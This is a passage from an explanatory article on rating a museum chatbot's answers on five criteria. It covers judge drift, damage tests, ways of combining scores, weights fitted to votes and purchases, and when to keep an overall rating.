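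A change of −133 would be proportional to a drop of about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. If the museum switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 while testing a new version of its chatbot, a shift of that size could hide a real improvement. The two Sonnet updates moved scores in opposite directions, so a developer could not use these changes to predict the next one.

Keeping the old judge isn't always possible. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, when the provider restricted it as an old model. The alternative is to have the old and new judges score the same texts and compare the results. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, −19 points, took about 100 essays.

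### A test routine for the museum

The museum can start with answers that deserve full marks and deliberately make them worse. Each row below shows a change to a good answer to the question about Sunday visits. The expected results follow from the definitions of the five criteria.

| Damage | Scores that should fall | Scores that should stay |
|---|---|---|
| Add five true sentences about the museum's history | Relevance | The other four |
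| Delete the closing time | Informativeness | The other four |
| Give an old closing time that appears in the retrieved page | Correctness, informativeness | Relevance, clarity, hallucination |
| Replace the real parking with an invented car park | Correctness, informativeness, hallucination | Relevance, clarity |
| Rewrite it as "Sun 10–16, free, ent. Mill Ln, P at rear" | Clarity | The other four |

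Twenty good answers with five damaged copies each make 120 texts. Raters should see them in random order, mixed with ordinary answers, and no person should score two copies of the same answer. An LLM judge should also score the undamaged answers twice, because its scores vary a little even when the text is the same. A reasonable standard is that the damage lowers the intended scores by at least one point on average and changes the others no more than rescoring an undamaged answer does.

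The pattern of failures suggests what to change. If padding lowers clarity as well as relevance, the raters are probably counting length twice, and the instructions need revising. If deleting the closing time changes no scores, the raters may not be using the list of called-for facts. If the old closing time lowers even the clarity score, halo is the likely cause, and the museum should try having a judge score one criterion per request, or people score one per session.

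The developer can then make a correlation table from the scores for the 200 real answers, covering all ten pairs of criteria. For each pair, the table should show the correlation within one rater's scores and the correlation between one rater's scores on the first criterion and another rater's scores on the second. The 50 answers that two members of staff both scored are enough for a rough check of correctness against hallucination. The table should also show the spread of scores on each criterion, so that nobody mistakes a criterion on which every answer scored 5 for one that is unrelated to the rest.

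Those 50 answers can also serve as the fixed set for checking the judge after every update. The museum has to store the question, the retrieved passages and that day's visitor information with each answer. Otherwise a change in opening hours would turn correct answers into false ones. For each answer, the developer subtracts the old judge's score from the new judge's. If s is the standard deviation of these differences and m is the number of answers, the smallest average shift that the test will detect about 80% of the time is roughly

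2.8 × s ÷ √m

If s is 0.6 points, the developer can detect a shift of about 0.24 points with 50 answers, or about 0.38 points with 20. The developer should run this check separately for each criterion, because an update could make the judge stricter about relevance and more lenient about informativeness without changing the average.

When the test detects a shift, the simplest response is to rescore the previous chatbot's 200 answers with the new judge, which would cost a few dollars at most. The same judge has then scored both chatbots. Comparing the new judge with the human scores in the fixed set is still necessary, because an update can make a judge less accurate without changing its average score.

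### When to merge two criteria

A high correlation isn't enough reason to merge two criteria. If every false statement in the museum chatbot's answers happened to be invented, correctness and hallucination would correlate almost perfectly. But once one of the museum's pages went out of date, the chatbot could repeat a false statement from it without inventing anything, and the museum would need both scores again.

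The damage test is better evidence. If damage aimed at either of two criteria lowers both scores about equally, even after the museum has clarified the definitions and tried separate requests, it should consider merging them. It should also check that one rater's scores on the first criterion predict another rater's scores on the second as well as on the first. If they do, the raters are treating the two names as one quality.

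Before merging two scores, the museum should try other raters. If people pass the damage test and the LLM judge fails it, the museum needs a different judge, or people to rate those criteria. If everyone fails, the last question is whether the two faults need different repairs. An instruction to keep answers short, for instance, might fix both padding and wordiness. If raters can't tell these apart, the museum could merge relevance and clarity into one score for how easily visitors find what they asked for, and lose little. It shouldn't merge correctness and informativeness on the same grounds, because a chatbot told to include more facts may get more of them wrong. If raters can't separate those two, the museum should go back to checking individual claims and whether each answer includes the facts the question calls for.

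## Combining the scores, and when to keep an overall rating

A museum with trustworthy scores for two chatbots still has to decide how much padding is as bad as one invented fact before it can choose between them. More careful rating can't settle this, because the answer depends on what the museum and its visitors care about.

### Two systems with the same average

Suppose systems X and Y get these average scores, where a 5 for hallucination means none.

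| System | Relevance | Informativeness | Correctness | Clarity | Hallucination | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Y | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4.0 |

X gives visitors every fact they ask for in clear sentences, but it often adds an invented one on the same subject, such as a second car park that doesn't exist. Y keeps to what the museum's documents support, but it leaves facts out and is harder to read. X and Y have the same plain average, but other ways of combining the same ten numbers can give them different overall scores.

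| Rule | X | Y | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 4.00 | 4.00 | Neither |
| Average with correctness and hallucination counted double | 3.57 | 4.29 | Y |
| Average that uses only the lower of correctness and hallucination | 4.25 | 3.75 | X |
| Harmonic mean | 3.49 | 3.80 | Y |
| Minimum of 4 for both correctness and hallucination | Fails | Passes | Y |

A weighted average multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the results and divides by the total weight. For X, doubling the weights of correctness and hallucination gives (5 + 5 + 2 × 3 + 5 + 2 × 2) ÷ 7, or 3.57. When correctness counts twice as much as clarity, two extra points of clarity make up for one lost point of correctness.

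A museum that uses the plain average because it seems neutral has still decided that a point of clarity is worth a point of correctness. If correctness and hallucination each have weight k and the other criteria have weight 1, X's weighted scores add up to 15 + 5k and Y's to 10 + 10k. The two tie when k is 1, Y leads when k is higher, and X leads when it is lower.

The third rule avoids penalising a fabrication twice. Even the plain average penalises it under both correctness and hallucination, and doubling both weights gives those two criteria four-sevenths of the total. If the museum counts only the lower of the two scores, X gets (5 + 5 + 5 + 2) ÷ 4, or 4.25, and moves ahead of Y. Y then leads only if that combined score has a weight above about 1.7. Before it picks any weights, the museum should therefore decide whether to penalise fabrication twice.

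The harmonic mean divides the number of scores by the sum of 1 ÷ each score. It works like F1 but for any number of scores. Low scores affect it most, so X's 2 for hallucination lowers it.

If nearly every answer gets a 5 for clarity, even giving clarity a heavy weight will hardly change the order when the museum ranks individual answers.

### When strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another

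An average lets any strength offset any weakness. That is reasonable for relevance and clarity, because padding adds a few seconds of reading and good wording saves a few. It makes less sense for clarity and correctness, because clear wording doesn't correct a false closing time and may make the visitor more likely to act on it. In their rubric survey, Chen and colleagues describe this as a general problem with weighted sums, which treat every criterion's contribution as independent although some criteria matter only if the answer has already met another.

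A minimum prevents this kind of offsetting. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used one in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* when they tested a sales chatbot for a Chinese matchmaking platform. In the second round, one version averaged 2.99 for quality and the other 2.91. The higher-scoring version failed one critical safety case, in which it had to recognise a user's mild refusal, so the team rejected it and approved the other.

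They also used caps, which are less drastic than minimums. If a user refused at least three times and the seller kept pushing, the conversation could score no more than 2.4 out of 5 overall. After five refusals, the cap fell to 2.0. The museum could similarly cap an answer's combined score at 2 if it contains an invented claim, however well it is worded. The answer would still count towards the chatbot's average.

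Setting a minimum for a system's average score can hide serious faults. If 150 of the museum's 200 answers score 5 for hallucination and the other 50 score 1, the average is 4.0, so the system passes a minimum of 4 even though a quarter of its answers contain serious fabrications. Limiting the share of bad answers is safer, for instance by allowing invented claims in no more than 2% of all answers. But four bad answers out of 200, which is 2%, are compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. A museum that needs more certainty has to allow fewer than four bad answers or rate more answers.

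Minimums also let a small difference decide whether a system passes. A system that averages 3.9 fails and one that averages 4.0 passes, even if a slightly more lenient judge would have passed both. Minimums therefore suit faults that the museum would not accept, however good the answers were otherwise. It can then use an average to choose the best of the systems that pass.

The right rule depends on who a mistake would harm. A visitor can't easily check an answer before driving to a car park that doesn't exist, so the museum should choose Y for its public chatbot. But if its staff want a chatbot to suggest exhibition ideas and will check every fact before using it, they could reasonably choose X.

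### Weights learned from votes

Instead of choosing the weights, a developer can estimate them from people's overall preferences. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) collected 1.3 million existing preferences between pairs of long answers. For a sample of 5,074 pairs, they used software and language models to score each answer on nine criteria, then fitted a logistic regression. In its usual form, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in the chatbots' strengths replaced by a weighted sum of the differences between the two answers' scores. The last column of the table shows how often an answer would win if it scored one unit higher than the other on that criterion and the same on the rest, assuming the weights apply directly to the scores.

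| Criterion | Weight | Chance of winning with one more unit |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.59 | 64% |
| Completeness | 0.41 | 60% |
| Conciseness | 0.17 | 54% |
| Use of examples | 0.12 | 53% |
| Fluency | 0.09 | 52% |
| Factuality | 0.05 | 51% |
| Specificity | 0.04 | 51% |
| Grammar | −0.04 | 49% |
| Relevance | −0.31 | 42% |

This simple regression picked the preferred answer 68.3% of the time. The three LLM judges, which read both answers and chose the better one, did so 68.3% to 69.4% of the time. The regression is also easier to inspect, because anyone can see which criteria drove a prediction.

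The negative weight for relevance doesn't show that people dislike relevant answers. Jahan and colleagues suggest that long-winded answers may score well on relevance and still lose. Another possible explanation is overlap between the criteria. Suppose coherence has a correlation of 0.5 with winning, relevance has one of 0.3, and the two criteria have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. In an ordinary regression on standardised scores, the weight for relevance is

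(0.3 − 0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8²) = −0.28

Relevant answers win more often in this example, but relevance gets a negative weight because its link with winning turns negative after adjusting for coherence. This weight can help predict votes, but a developer who used it as a target would reward padding.

The small weight for factuality is more worrying. If the scores run from 1 to 5, a completely accurate answer would beat a completely inaccurate one only 55% of the time, other things being equal. Voters may care about accuracy but fail to notice errors. If every voter would deduct two points for a false statement but only one in five notices it, the average deduction is 0.4 points, which is what a regression would estimate. The crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues also gave false statements much less weight than refusals.

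Two features of the data may have lowered the weight further. The automatic factuality scores contain errors, which tend to shrink a weight. Also, about 70% of the sampled pairs came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a comment counted as preferred if it got a higher score than an earlier one, and people upvote comments for many reasons besides accuracy.

To apply these weights to the museum's two systems, we can match completeness to informativeness, factuality to correctness, and coherence roughly to clarity. Hallucination has no counterpart, so it doesn't affect the result. The formula predicts that X's answers would beat Y's 83% of the time. That may be a fair forecast of how visitors would vote before their trip, but it is a poor reason to choose X, which would send them to a car park that doesn't exist.

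### Weights for each rater

A single set of weights also hides differences between raters. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) fitted weights to individual raters instead. Its 24 professional annotators judged conversations with chatbots that answered questions about Microsoft's cloud services. Each annotator answered nine questions about a conversation on a scale of 1 to 4, eight on separate qualities such as conciseness and one on overall user satisfaction.

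GPT-3.5 answered the same nine questions, one per request, and gave a probability for each possible answer. A small neural network then used all of those probabilities to predict what a particular annotator would say. In simplified form, its prediction for rater a is

predicted rating = sum of (shared weight + rater a's adjustment) × judge's score

The shared weights capture what the raters have in common, while the adjustments capture how each rater differs, including any habit of giving mostly high or mostly low scores. The training data consisted of only 250 artificial conversations and 741 sets of ratings.

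When Hashemi and colleagues adjusted only GPT-3.5's overall score to each rater, the predictions improved but were still poor. Adding scores for the eight separate criteria reduced the typical error to below 0.5 points, about half that of the unadjusted judge. Scores on separate criteria can therefore contain information about a person's overall opinion that the judge's overall score lacks.

The method still doesn't determine whose opinion the museum should follow. If one rater never notices false statements, an accurate prediction of that rater's scores won't account for them either. When raters want different things, somebody has to decide whether to average their predicted ratings, favour the experts or give priority to the least satisfied group.

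### Criteria that predicted purchases

A developer could fit the weights to what people do after a conversation instead of to voters' opinions. Chen and colleagues tried this in the matchmaking study. They sampled 60 sales conversations, 25 of which had led to a purchase, and had Claude Opus 4.6 score them on seven criteria. The sellers in these conversations were people, so the results may not carry over to chatbots.

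| Score | Rank correlation with purchase |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the customer needs | 0.37 |
| Pacing, or knowing when to push and when to wait | 0.35 |
| Remembering earlier parts of the conversation | 0.02 |
| All seven criteria, equal weights | 0.23 |
| All seven criteria, the team's original weights | 0.27 |
| Pacing raised to 40%, memory removed | 0.35 |

The original combined score predicted purchases less well than either of the two best criteria did alone. Criteria that had little to do with buying seem to have diluted the useful ones. Changing the weights recovered most of the loss, but the reweighted score was still no better than the single best criterion.

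The differences are uncertain because each correlation, based on 60 conversations, could easily be wrong by 0.2. The team also didn't test whether the gap between the combined score and its best parts could be due to chance. When they fitted weights to three-quarters of the conversations and tested them on the rest, the correlation averaged 0.29 over four such tests, with a standard deviation of 0.39. Cause and effect are also unclear, because a customer who already wants to buy makes the seller's pacing look good.

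Weights fitted to purchases could reward pressuring customers into purchases they later regret, even if the weights predicted purchases perfectly. When the team separately examined successful sales, half showed signs of broken trust afterwards, and 43% of the customers mentioned a refund. The sellers had also used urgency to close sales, and some buyers were elderly parents who bought on impulse late at night.

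The museum would face the same difficulty with its own outcomes. It could count how often visitors repeat a question, but a visitor who believes a false closing time has no reason to ask again. Complaints at the door would be a better sign of false answers, but few people would complain about padding.

### What an overall rating can catch

The problems with combining scores are one reason to keep an overall rating. Another is that it takes less work, since 200 answers need 200 decisions instead of the 1,000 needed to rate them on five criteria. The survey by Chen and colleagues also cites a test in which giving an LLM judge a rubric brought only a marginal improvement at more than eight times the computing cost. If the museum only wants to know which version people choose, it can ask them. In the tests by Jahan and colleagues, giving GPT-4o detailed definitions of all nine criteria raised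 its accuracy at predicting preferences only from 69.4% to 69.8%.

An overall rating can also reflect qualities that nobody thought to list. Li and colleagues found that LLM judges given a rubric are more prone to overlook qualities it doesn't mention. According to the survey, rubrics also separate poor answers from acceptable ones better than they separate good answers from excellent ones. When two answers both score 5 on every criterion, a direct comparison may still show that readers prefer one.

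Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024) prove in *CARMO* that any fixed list of criteria misses some possible standard of quality. With 200 answers, the 200 scores on one criterion form a point in a 200-dimensional space. The weighted sums of five such sets of scores, plus a constant, fill at most six dimensions, leaving at least 194 in which a measure of quality could vary without any weighted sum tracking it.

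As a simpler example, suppose half of a chatbot's users want one line and the other half want a full explanation. If short answers please the first group exactly as much as they annoy the second, a brevity score has no correlation with satisfaction, so weighting it differently won't help. The criterion "is as long as this question needs" would work, but the evaluator would have to define it for each question.

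Because fixed criteria can fail, Gupta and colleagues propose having a language model write new criteria for every question. In their tests with GPT-4o, this raised accuracy only slightly, from 91.4% with an established rubric-based method to 93.3% on one set of human preferences, and from 55.2% to 57.7% on another. The proof may also use a measure of quality that no user cares about, and the researchers present it as an insight into how fixed criteria can fail, not as a refutation of using them in practice.

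Writing new criteria for every question also makes results harder to compare, because the same model may write different ones each time. The survey suggests keeping a stable set of broad criteria and changing only the detailed items under them. The museum does this if it keeps the five criteria and lists, for each question, the facts the answer should include.

### Overall and separate scores for essays

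LLM judges may also give overall scores more accurately than scores on separate criteria. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, had five openly available models score nearly 40,000 student essays from three collections. The table shows the results for the most accurate model, Llama 3.1 70B, with the better of two prompts for each collection. The agreement figures are quadratic weighted kappas.

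| Collection | What the model scored | Agreement with people | Average difference from people's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | One overall score, 1 to 6 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| DREsS | Three criteria, 1 to 5 | 0.41 | −0.19 |
| ELLIPSE | Six criteria, 1 to 5 | 0.32 | −0.66 |

The gap looks like strong support for overall scoring, but much of it comes from severity. On ELLIPSE, the model's agreement with people was 0.57 for cohesion and only 0.20 for grammar, where it scored essays about a point too low. Quadratic weighted kappa is

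2 × covariance ÷ (variance of people's scores + variance of model's scores + average difference²)

where covariance measures how far the two sets of scores rise and fall together. An average difference of one point makes the bottom of this fraction much larger. Applying the formula to the published averages and spreads suggests that adding the missing point back to the grammar scores would raise agreement from 0.20 to about 0.49. The same correction on all six criteria would raise the ELLIPSE average from 0.32 to about 0.50, which closes more than half of the gap with overall scoring. Five essays were enough to detect the severity on grammar.

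The remaining gap is hard to interpret because the three collections contain different essays. People's overall scores on ASAP 2.0 also correlated with essay length at 0.71, compared with 0.18 and 0.37 for the separate scores in the other collections. Overall scores that follow length so closely are probably easier for a model to match, though longer essays may well be better. Kucia and colleagues tested none of the leading commercial models, which may handle separate criteria better.

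The prompt results give some support to using both methods, because written criteria can improve a judgement even when the judge gives only one number. A full description of what each score means raised agreement on the overall score from 0.53 to 0.60. But on ELLIPSE, full descriptions of all six criteria lowered agreement from 0.32 to 0.24.

### Scoring first and judging last

Evaluators can use both kinds of rating, but the order matters. In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony explain that people form an overall impression quickly, change it slowly and interpret new facts to fit it. The article therefore recommends scoring each important quality separately, using only the evidence for that quality, and making an overall judgement only after all the scores are in.

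The idea goes back to 1956, when Kahneman was serving in the Israeli Army. Interviewers gave each recruit an overall rating, which predicted the recruit's later success poorly. Kahneman had the interviewers score six traits instead, including punctuality, sociability and sense of duty. The simple average of those scores predicted performance better than the old overall ratings. An intuitive rating that interviewers gave after scoring the traits was also useful, and combining it with the average worked best.

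Predicting how recruits will perform is different from rating chatbot answers, so the museum should treat this as a good reason to try the method, not as proof that it will work. The authors also advise against fixed weights, partly because executives dislike them and partly because they ignore how the criteria affect one another. They prefer to check make-or-break qualities first. That advice suits a single decision, such as whether to launch the chatbot, but fixed weights are more practical for testing a new version every week. Without them, a change in the result might come from a change in the judge's mood.

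The museum can combine the two ratings as follows:

1. Raters score the criteria separately, without giving or discussing an overall opinion.
2. The museum rejects any system that fails its minimum for correctness or hallucination.
3. For each answer in a sample, someone who hasn't scored it reads the answer and all five scores, then gives an overall rating from 1 to 5.
4. The museum subtracts the average of the five scores from the overall rating, and staff read the answers with the largest gaps in either direction.

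In the first example, the museum's chatbot gave a friendly answer, A, that included an invented visitor figure, and a brief answer, B. Answer A scored 3, 5, 3, 5 and 1, for an average of 3.4, while Answer B averaged 4.8. Both got an overall rating of 4, so the gap between the overall rating and the average was +0.6 for A and −0.8 for B.

A positive gap may mean that the overall rater missed a fault or didn't think it mattered. Staff can point out the invented figure and ask whether the rater would change the rating. If the rater lowers it, the separate criterion helped catch a fault the rater had missed. If the rater still gives a 4, the disagreement is about priorities, and the museum has to decide whether invented figures of this kind deserve such a low score.

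A negative gap may point to a quality missing from the list. If the rater says B sounds curt, and several other answers get the same complaint, the museum should add a criterion for tone. A single complaint could be a matter of taste, and small gaps are often due to chance, so it makes sense to ask a second person before changing anything.

An overall rating given after five scores isn't the same as an ordinary user's preference. Reading the scores draws attention to faults that a visitor might never notice, just as the list of errors primed the raters in the study by Hosking and colleagues. To learn what visitors would choose, the museum also needs a few people who have never seen the criteria to compare X's and Y's answers. If they prefer X while the informed raters prefer Y, X appeals to visitors but misleads them.

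### From profile to repair

Keeping the five scores is useful in practice mainly because different faults produce different score patterns. The fixes below are starting points, and staff should read several of the affected answers before making a change.

| Profile | Likely fault | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| Only relevance is low | Padding | Tell the chatbot to leave out facts that the question doesn't call for |
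| Only informativeness is low | Omission | See whether the retrieved passages contain the missing fact. If they don't, fix the search. If they do, change the instructions |
| Correctness and informativeness are low, hallucination is 5 | The chatbot copied a false or outdated statement | Correct the museum's page |
| Correctness and hallucination are low | Fabrication | Tell the chatbot to say when it lacks a fact, then check the search |
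| Only clarity is low | Poor wording, order or format | Give the chatbot examples of clear answers |
| Informativeness is 1, with relevance, correctness and hallucination blank | The chatbot declined to answer | Add the missing information, or relax the instructions if the chatbot already had it |
| All five scores are high, but the overall rating is low | A fault in a quality nobody listed, such as tone | Ask the raters what bothered them and consider a new criterion |
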